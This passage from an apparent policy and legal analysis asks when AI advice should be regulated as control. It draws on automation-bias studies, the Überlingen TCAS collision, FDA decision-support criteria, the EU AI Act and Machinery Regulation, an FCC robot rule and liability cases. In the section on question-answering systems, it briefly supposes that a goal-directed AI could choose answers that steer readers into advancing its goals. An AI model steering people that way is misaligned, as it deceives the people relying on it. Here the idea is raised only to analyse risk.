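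If the program is wrong in 2% of cases, it recommends 20 wrong doses in every 1,000. Nurses who catch 90% of these mistakes let 2 wrong doses through, while nurses who catch only 10% let 18 through and offer little more protection than if the program delivered the doses directly. The case for an exemption therefore depends largely on how often nurses catch mistakes, which researchers can measure.

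### What people do when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It also includes missing a problem because the system gave no alert.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a program that uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

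CORA's advice helped on average, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. But in 48 of those decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). Physicians ignored good advice at about the same rate, staying wrong in 61 of the 171 decisions (36%) in which CORA could have corrected them.

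A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much stronger effect. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two other studies compared right and wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students and other participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI decision and a heatmap. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested experienced and inexperienced clinicians with and without an AI tool.

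| Study and group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, all physicians | 90% (73% unaided) | 34% (52% unaided) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiographs, all participants | Up 13.4 points | Down 4.8 points |
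| Radiographs, students | Up 13.0 points | Down 9.6 points |
| Autism diagnosis, all clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The percentages for Chanda and colleagues are calculated from the counts in their paper. Working alone, the physicians correctly answered only 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong. An unaided baseline therefore matters, because part of their low final score reflects hard questions. The autism figures may have the same problem.

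Experience helped the radiologists but didn't protect them fully. The results probably overstate the effect in routine work, because Dratsch and colleagues simulated the product and made almost a third of its later suggestions wrong. Radiologists who used such an unreliable product every day might learn to distrust it.

The harm can be much smaller when the model is accurate and experts examine the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings, about one in 440, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. That definition probably leaves out readings the pathologist would have gotten wrong anyway, so the ratio of 12 to 120 isn't directly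 comparable with the 35% in the dermatology study. Still, the gap suggests that f varies a great deal with the task and the user.

### Whether explanations and warnings help

One possible remedy is to show people the basis for advice. In the dermatology study, this helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its sources kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Apparent support also raised the share who adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%.

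These physicians read the evidence and were misled by it, rather than following the program blindly. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, however, which limits the comparison. A confusing question could have made a physician both more generous toward the sources and less sure of their own answer.

Visual explanations have also had disappointing results. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

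Warnings look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. The disease, the samples and the AI were all fictitious, and participants had no medical knowledge to use, so the result may not apply to doctors. It also may not apply to a warning that someone has seen every day for a year.

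Experience with a tool may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians had difficulty learning from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. They faced a simple choice between giving a treatment and withholding it, with much less information than a doctor normally has. The experimenters didn't tell them whether the AI had been validated, and suspect that many assumed it had.

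The dermatology results don't support a general rule that people should trust AI advice less. CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the decisions, according to the paper's counts, so physicians who always adopted it would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved. By checking its answers, they lost more right answers than they gained. *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in randomized trials of diagnosis and patient management, where physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

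Routinely following a program's advice can therefore be sensible. But a hospital that tells its staff to follow the advice can't also count on them to catch the program's mistakes. If the staff's job is to carry out the advice, the evidence for safety has to come from the program itself, as it would if a machine carried out the advice.

### Collision advice that pilots must obey

In aviation, some automated advice has already become mandatory. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The European Union (2025) defines such systems as providing "advice to the pilot", but European rules require pilots to follow the most urgent kind of advice.

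TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with data such as altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest point and should look for the other plane without maneuvering. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". If both planes have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

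The crew should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At that rate, a plane whose crew reacts in time moves about 700 feet before the closest point. If the crew hesitates for ten more seconds, the plane moves 250 feet less.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace and moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. The last minute went as follows:

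- 21:34:42: Both crews heard the traffic warning.
- 21:34:49: The controller told the passenger crew to descend.
- 21:34:56: TCAS told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger jet's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The cargo crew followed its advisory.
- 21:35:03: The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated the instruction to descend.
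- 21:35:24: TCAS told the passenger crew to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: The planes collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, BFU, names two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the passenger crew kept descending after a TCAS advisory to climb. But the investigators also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The passenger jet's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the cargo operator's manual required crews to follow TCAS. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that each crew had acted as its training required.

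If both crews had obeyed TCAS, their planes would have moved apart. The passenger crew instead chose a human's judgment over TCAS, which is what people often hope a human in the loop will do. Such an independent override isn't always a safeguard. Here it was dangerous because the advice TCAS gave one crew depended on the other crew following theirs.

The present rule leaves little room for such a choice. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of the European rule, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots may not maneuver in the opposite direction, and the controller may not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still leaves the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert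 a collision. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' description of TCAS as "a semi-automatic system", which fits this arrangement better than "advice" does.

Even so, pilots are unreliable actuators because they often don't follow advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 collision-avoidance advisories from a year of radar data for busy European airspace. Pilots followed between 38% and 55% of them correctly, depending on the method and how long after the advisory compliance was measured. For advisories to climb or descend, the share never exceeded 33%.

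Many of the failures were partial. Under the method that allows for a pilot's reaction time, another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak after eight seconds. The stricter method counted 34% as going the opposite way, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect is too high. They didn't study the reasons, and radar measures a plane's vertical speed less precisely than its own instruments do.

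Engineers responded by automating the maneuver. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research program, argues for connecting TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often don't respond as the system expects. Airbus had already built such a function, and its *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents the function as a response to Überlingen. The autopilot flies the maneuver while the crew monitors it and can take over at any time. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of these situations, based on more than 130,000 flights.

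Connecting TCAS to the autopilot lets it carry out a maneuver instead of only advising the pilot, but the software that chooses between climbing and descending does the same job in both cases. A wrong choice was already dangerous when pilots had orders to follow it, so it would make little sense to demand strong evidence for that software only after that connection.

### How US law tests clinical advice

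US medical law has a test for which advice needs regulation, and it doesn't depend on whether a system has actuators. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device only if the software meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the section.

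Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from systems that measure the body. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. The guidance describes a continuum between the two, and in one of its examples, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats are already a pattern.

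To meet **criterion 2**, the software must display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a radiologist's written report or a treatment guideline.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software for patients doesn't meet this criterion, so an insulin dose calculator for people with diabetes is a device even though it only advises. Software that gives professionals a ranked list of treatments can meet it, but software that gives a specific directive in place of their judgment can't. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends that option and otherwise meets the criteria.

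Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data.

According to the National Law Review, the January 2026 revision removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed criterion 3. The FDA now addresses urgency mainly under criterion 4, reasoning that a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), however, describes the FDA's treatment of urgency as spread across both criteria. The FDA deleted a leftover reference to time-critical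 decisions in a corrected version on January 29, but several examples still cite criteria 3 and 4 together.

The move rarely changes the outcome, since failing either criterion makes the software a device. Another law firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. But the reasoning is better, because urgency removes the time a person would need to find out that a recommendation is wrong, without changing what kind of output it is.

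The guidance gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Not a device, or the FDA doesn't intend to enforce | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar data | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
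| Suggests next steps from laboratory glucose results | Checks glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes and alerts a professional |
| Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies |

Nothing in the right-hand column moves machinery. The depression software isn't for urgent decisions, and it counts as a device only because the professional can't check the basis for its advice. The dosing program that advises a nurse would also be a device, because it analyzes repeated readings from the patient's monitor.

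The test has two weaknesses as a model for other fields. Criterion 1 depends on the type of data, so it covers even software that measures an image without time pressure for an expert who will measure it again. Criterion 4 requires the software to enable a review but sets no standard for how well the review works. The dermatologists could see CORA's sources, and they made some of their worst decisions when they read them. A stronger test would require makers to measure how often users catch planted mistakes.

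The evidence on urgency is also weaker than the guidance implies. The FDA states that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, but Cooley points out that the agency still cites only one article for its concern about this bias, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that many medical authors also worry about time pressure and heavy workloads. The time limits on any human supervision are a firmer basis for the rule, since nobody can review advice that takes longer to check than the patient can wait.

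### A very capable system that only answers questions

The objection becomes harder to dismiss as systems improve. Suppose a system knew far more than any human expert but could only answer questions, with no motors, accounts or software tools. Holden Karnofsky called such systems "tool AI" in a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route that the driver is free to ignore.

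*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a related idea, a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. Both parts would represent their own uncertainty. The system would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and would have no goals that its answers could serve.

The safety of this proposal depends more on the system having no goals than on its having no actuators. A system with a goal could choose answers that lead readers to advance it, since readers can act physically, spend money and operate machines. A system without one could still make mistakes, but they should not be designed to mislead anyone. However, Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan, which can't show that training would keep a very capable system from acquiring goals.

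Even an honest system could cause physical harm through people. If it designed a chemical process that no engineer fully understood, engineers could decide whether to build the plant, but they couldn't independently confirm that it was safe. The system's past success would give them good reason to go ahead. As a system makes errors less often, people tend to follow its advice without question more often, because they have less reason to doubt each answer. The total number of errors may still fall, but people are least likely to catch the ones that remain.

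People also have reasons to connect a good advisory system to machinery. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to act will outperform those that only advise, which gives users an incentive to let them act. TCAS is a modest example. Its designers added the autopilot because pilots were too slow and imprecise. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. Its answers would then directly determine what another machine does.

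The lack of actuators still gives people time to compare answers, ask other experts and try a design on a small scale, and it prevents the system from doing damage in the seconds before anyone looks. These benefits disappear if people skip those steps, so lacking actuators makes the system safer only if people follow procedures for using this time.

### When advice should count as control

Three conditions determine whether advice deserves the treatment given to control:

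- Time pressure: people have to act before they could check the advice.
- No independent check: they lack the information or skill to find a mistake, however long they have.
- Routine compliance: they nearly always follow the advice, or a procedure requires them to.

Advice works as a command only if people follow it, since advice that everyone ignores controls nothing. But people may verify advice every time before following it, so they must also lack either the time or the means to check it. A pilot with 35 seconds to act has no time to investigate, for example, and an engineer may have no way to check the advice even with a year to do so.

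| Advice | Time to check | Independent check | Compliance | Treat as control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS resolution advisory | Seconds | Weak, especially at night | Required, though imperfect | Yes |
| Adaptive traffic signal | Seconds | Drivers may not see cross traffic | Required and nearly universal | Yes |
| Sepsis alarm | Short | Staff can examine the patient | Depends on the ward | Yes, if staff treat without examining |
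| Suggested mammogram category | Usually enough | Radiologist sees the image | High in one experiment | Only if working radiologists defer as much |
| Ranked cancer drugs with full studies | Days | Oncologist can read the studies | Depends on the clinic | No, if oncologists read them |
| Chatbot's advice on lifting | Enough before the lift, little during it | Training and colleagues | Unknown | Usually not |

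TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, shows why required compliance should count even when people comply badly. Its maker designs it assuming that pilots will obey, and the safety of the other aircraft's crew depends on their doing so. The same conditions matter for software that recommends military targets, whatever the formal role of the person who approves them.

If rules treat advice as control, the maker can't cite the presence of a person as its main evidence of safety. It has to show how often the advice is wrong and how bad the results would be, but it doesn't have to give a chatbot an emergency stop. EASA takes a similar approach in its proposal to require qualification for aviation tools when people rely on their output without verifying it.

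Regulators can assess the first two conditions fairly well before a product goes on sale, but how closely people follow its advice depends on where it is used and can change over time. Nurses may double-check a new dosing program for a month, find no mistakes and stop checking. Staff cuts may leave them no time to check, and a manager who asks for a written reason each time a nurse overrides the program makes it easier to follow the advice. A classification made at approval could therefore become wrong even if the software stays the same. Hospitals could detect the shift by recording how often staff override the program and occasionally testing whether they notice a deliberate mistake in a simulated case.

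## How the law defines regulated machines, safety components and products

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in machines mainly according to whether a system protects people or could endanger them by failing. A US restriction on imported robots is based on the country of manufacture and the risks of a network connection. Product liability law distinguishes products from information. A product's maker may owe compensation even if it was careful, while a publisher of information usually owes nothing without proof that it was careless. Because these laws use different tests, the same system can be covered by one and not another.

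### What makes an AI system high-risk in the EU

In *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can "influence physical or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to cover both the lifting robot and the nurse's chatbot, so it does not separate machines from software.

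The Act's most demanding duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses, including ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit, which involve no machinery. It also lists safety components for managing road traffic, which might cover the adaptive traffic signals even though they have no single body.

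The other route, Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as elevators, toys and medical devices. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product or its maker's procedures.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that Article 6(1) of the Act makes no product high-risk automatically, so robots and other embodied systems are not high-risk merely because they are embodied. One of its examples is an AI system in a farm robot or drone that is used to forecast crop yields. The robot has a body and actuators, but a bad forecast normally endangers nobody, so the forecasting system is not a safety component.

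AI without a body can be high-risk under the same article. According to the draft, the same rules apply whether a company builds the AI into a machine or supplies it as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. A supplier of dosing software therefore can't avoid the rules by running it on a remote server instead of inside the pump.

### Two ways to be a safety component

The EU revised the definition of a safety component in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favor, with 174 abstentions.

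The new Article 3(14) keeps two alternative tests:

- Purpose: the component fulfills a safety function. The amendment adds that such a component must have the intended purpose of preventing or reducing danger to people or property.
- Failure: the component's failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines its intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft, the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials show what that purpose is. The provider has less control over the result of the failure test, which depends on how the system can fail and what would happen if it did.

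The amendment also added an exclusion in Article 6(1a), under which AI is not a safety component if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimization, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), the exclusion doesn't cover any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A company therefore can't rely on the exclusion by calling its product an efficiency tool if the product's failure would endanger people.

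The Commission wrote its draft before the July amendment, but its examples fit the new text well. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns when a family is home and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a high bill.

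The European Commission's list of failures includes late outputs, gradual drift and loss of availability as well as wrong answers, so a correct decision can count as a failure if it arrives after its deadline. Harm includes serious psychological injury, but purely financial loss is not endangerment. Losses like those of Knight Capital, the brokerage whose software ran out of control for 45 minutes, would not meet the endangerment test, however fast they grew.

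Neither test requires an actuator. The draft treats detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping that maintenance could hurt someone. A program that only predicts when an elevator's brakes will wear out and messages a technician can therefore be a safety component, just as software that applies the brakes can.

The new wording is unclear about damage to property. Article 3(14) mentions property, while the exception in Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, a system might optimize how robots stack crates at night in an empty building, where a failure would topple the stacks and destroy the goods. The system seems to meet the failure test in the definition, but its maker could argue that the exclusion for optimization applies and that the exception does not. A regulator could answer that a system able to destroy property is not "solely" for non-safety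 purposes.

### A route planner and a person detector

Suppose mobile robots carry shelves through a warehouse where people also work. One AI system plans their routes to keep each trip as short as possible. Another analyzes camera images and makes a robot slow down or stop when a person is nearby.

The person detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The Commission gives almost the same example, an AI vision system that detects people in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop.

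The route planner's purpose is efficiency, so its status depends on what happens if it fails, and identical code could be a safety component in one warehouse but not in another. If the planner sends a robot into an aisle where someone is working and an independent detector stops the robot, the failure causes a delay and the exclusion in Article 6(1a) applies. If the robots have no detector and the planner alone keeps them out of occupied aisles, the same failure puts a robot in someone's path, and the planner is a safety component under Article 6(1b).

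| AI system in the warehouse | Purpose | Likely result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Prevent injury | Robot hits someone | Yes |
| Route planner backed by an independent detector | Shorten trips | Delay | Probably not |
| Route planner that alone keeps robots away from people | Shorten trips | Robot enters an occupied aisle | Yes |
| Forecast of brake wear, sent to a technician | Prevent brake failure | Worn brakes stay in use | Yes |
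| Chatbot that answers questions about orders | Assist staff | Wrong delivery date | No |

This gives the robots' manufacturer a good reason to install an independent detector. But any detector will sometimes miss people. If it misses one person in 10,000 and the robots normally come near people 100 times a day, it will miss someone about once every 100 days. If a faulty planner sends robots through busy aisles and raises encounters to 1,000 a day, the detector will miss someone about once every 10 days.

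The amended Act doesn't specify how reliable a safeguard must be for the failures it guards against to stop counting as dangerous. The Commission's draft describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, which would favor including the planner in this example. But it also requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, which would favor leaving out a planner whose failures the detector almost always catches. A manufacturer that relies on the exclusion should therefore measure how its detector performs both when the planner fails and in normal traffic.

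### Which machines need an outside assessment

A safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the condition on outside assessment. The relevant law for the warehouse robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation.

The regulation's main definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and equipped with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. The definition doesn't require AI, sensors or feedback. A teleoperated arm and the old spray-painting robot that could not perceive what was in front of it both meet the definition. The talking robot on the bedside table doesn't, because it has no moving parts. The regulation excludes weapons, most vehicles, many household appliances and machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories.

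The regulation sorts machinery into three groups:

- For categories in Part A of its Annex I, an outside body must take part in the assessment.
- For categories in Part B, manufacturers may assess their own products, but only if they follow official EU standards, or equivalent specifications, that cover all the relevant safety requirements.
- For all other machinery, manufacturers assess their own products.

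When the Commission decides which categories belong on these lists, it must consider how severe and reversible the harm would be and whether people could avoid it. These factors are better measures of danger than the presence of a moving part, since a harmless conveyor also has one.

Under the Commission's draft, categories in both Part A and Part B meet the AI Act's condition. A Part B product is still high-risk if its manufacturer assesses it, because the law still subjects that type of product to extra scrutiny. The AI Act doesn't force the manufacturer to hire an outside body. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product doesn't meet the condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

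One of Part A's six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in. People disagree about what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a trained model qualifies even if it stops learning before deployment, because it evolved during training and the results appear when it operates. On a narrower reading, a model that no longer changes is not self-evolving.

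Intertek has a commercial interest in a reading that requires more testing. But its reading fits the likely reason for the rule, since a frozen vision model can be just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. The narrower reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

Whether the warehouse's person detector meets the condition may depend on how companies sell it. Part B lists protective devices designed to detect people, so a detector sold separately would probably meet the condition under either reading. If the robot's manufacturer builds the detector in, the result could depend on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

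The warehouse operator can also take on the manufacturer's duties. Suppose it connects a faster route planner that the manufacturer did not foresee, and the increased risk means the robots need new protective devices. The European Union calls this a substantial modification and treats anyone who makes one professionally as the manufacturer of the affected machine.

### What changed for machinery in 2026

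The July amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products. For Section B products, only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the Act apply under Article 2, so the detailed requirements have to come from the law on each product.

The Commission therefore has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, says this change was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time.

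AI in machinery is still regulated after the move. The person detector can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its manufacturer's safety duties will be in the Machinery Regulation, so the manufacturer won't have to reconcile two laws. The EU has promised a consistent level of protection. Whether protection stays the same depends on delegated acts that have until August 2028 to take effect.

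| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment, including the new definition of a safety component |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; latest date for the AI requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which reports that an official correction changed the date from the January 14 given in some older summaries. Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c) also start to apply on August 2, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, the warehouse robots must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, such as those on the reliability of control systems, but not necessarily the new ones for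 AI.

Medical devices stay in Section A. Under current EU rules on medical devices, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. The dosing program that advises a nurse is therefore probably high-risk as a product in its own right, even though it can't operate a pump. It would also be a regulated device under the US Food and Drug Administration's test for software that gives clinical advice.

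### A US rule for robots that walk or roll

One US definition depends on the robot's body. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety and security of Americans. FCC (2026) defines these devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots. New foreign-produced models generally can't get the authorization that most electronic devices need before companies can import, market or sell them in the US.

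The definition excludes vehicles, drones, fixed arms and medical devices. These exclusions would be strange in a law about physical injury, because a car can do far more damage than a robot dog, and a fixed factory arm can crush a worker who comes too close. The lifting robot holds frail patients in the air, but the rule might not cover it if it counts as a medical device.

The rule's purpose helps explain the exclusions. The national security agencies behind it mainly argued that relying on foreign robots could leave the US vulnerable to supply disruptions, and that a networked robot could let someone collect data on Americans or take control of the machine remotely. The agencies did consider physical danger, since a hijacked robot could hurt people, but their concern was who might control the robot and its supply chain, rather than errors such as a robot misjudging a patient's weight.

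The FCC added connected power inverters to the list on the same day, for much the same reasons. Inverters convert electricity from sources such as solar panels for use on the grid, and the agencies feared that foreign companies could switch them off or use them for surveillance. The FCC had already taken similar action on drones and consumer routers, so drones face scrutiny even though they fall outside the robot category. Separate Commerce Department rules restrict connected vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian technology, which may explain why the FCC's definition leaves vehicles out.

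Whether the rule covers a robot depends more on where it is made than on how it behaves. The rule covers a humanoid built abroad, whatever the nationality of its producer, but not an identical one built in the US. Companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorized earlier, and owners can keep using robots they already have. The rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, and the Department of War can approve a foreign device if it finds no unacceptable risk.

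A rule meant to prevent unsafe movement would be unlikely to allow so many exceptions, because an older model is at least as likely to fall on someone. This rule could still greatly affect which robots Americans encounter, because Chinese manufacturers account for more than 97% of humanoid shipments worldwide. But it gives little guidance on which robots need force limits or emergency stops.

### Software as a product in EU liability law

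The AI Act and the FCC rule mostly apply before a product is sold, while product liability applies after it injures someone. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This greatly helps the injured person when the evidence is inside a complicated model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. People disputed whether software was a product under the previous directive, which dates from 1985. The new one expressly includes software, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, mention AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

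A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this have to consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. A robot manufacturer therefore can't disclaim responsibility for unsafe behavior merely because the robot learned it in a customer's building.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to certain property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a software agent deleted a hospital's patient records, the hospital couldn't claim for the lost data under the directive. A patient who received the wrong drug because an allergy record was missing could have a claim for the injury.

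The recitals also state that information is not a product, so the liability rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The dosing program wired to a pump is easy to classify, because it is software and its wrong output directly injures the patient. A chatbot is harder to classify because, although the program is software, the nurse is harmed by a sentence it produced, and sentences are normally information.

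### Charts, mushrooms and horseradish

Courts had to distinguish products from information long before chatbots, and the most useful US cases concern aeronautical charts. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The airport chart's data were correct, but it showed the approach in two drawings that appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other 3. This could mislead a pilot about how low it was safe to fly. A federal appeals court accepted that the chart was a defective product.

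In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld a verdict against the chart's publisher even though the faulty landing procedure came from the government. The publisher had reproduced the procedure faithfully, but it was liable because it had turned the procedure into a chart and sold it to pilots.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with the help of an encyclopedia. The court held that the book's contents were ideas and expression, not a product. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing, and it found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

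The court distinguished the earlier cases by reasoning that a chart, like a compass, is a technical tool that people use directly, while the mushroom book was more like a book on how to use a compass. The court also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might count as a product.

The court's concern for free expression explains the outcome better than any difference in how people relied on the chart and the mushroom encyclopedia. Pilots flying in cloud have little time to question a chart, while mushroom pickers can wait for an expert to check what they picked. But many of the encyclopedia's readers were no more able than the pilots to find a mistake, and they also used the book as a tool. Whether advice works as a command is therefore a separate question from whether it is legally a product.

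The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept the horseradish on an ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a kind of service and was unrelated to the inherent qualities of the printed paper.

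The court decided *Krone* under the old directive, but the new directive's recital on information supports the same conclusion. If a chatbot repeated the horseradish mistake, its maker could argue that the answer is information, as the column was. An injured user could reply that the column was content printed in a newspaper, whereas the chatbot is designed to answer questions, so a dangerous answer shows that the software itself is defective.

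The user's argument is strongest for specialized software. A dose calculator's only purpose is to produce a correct dose, and the number it displays is much more like a chart than a newspaper column. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that accurately summarizes a newspaper article containing the error. European courts haven't settled the point, because the new directive doesn't apply to any product until after December 9.

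### Advisory programs and chatbots in US courts

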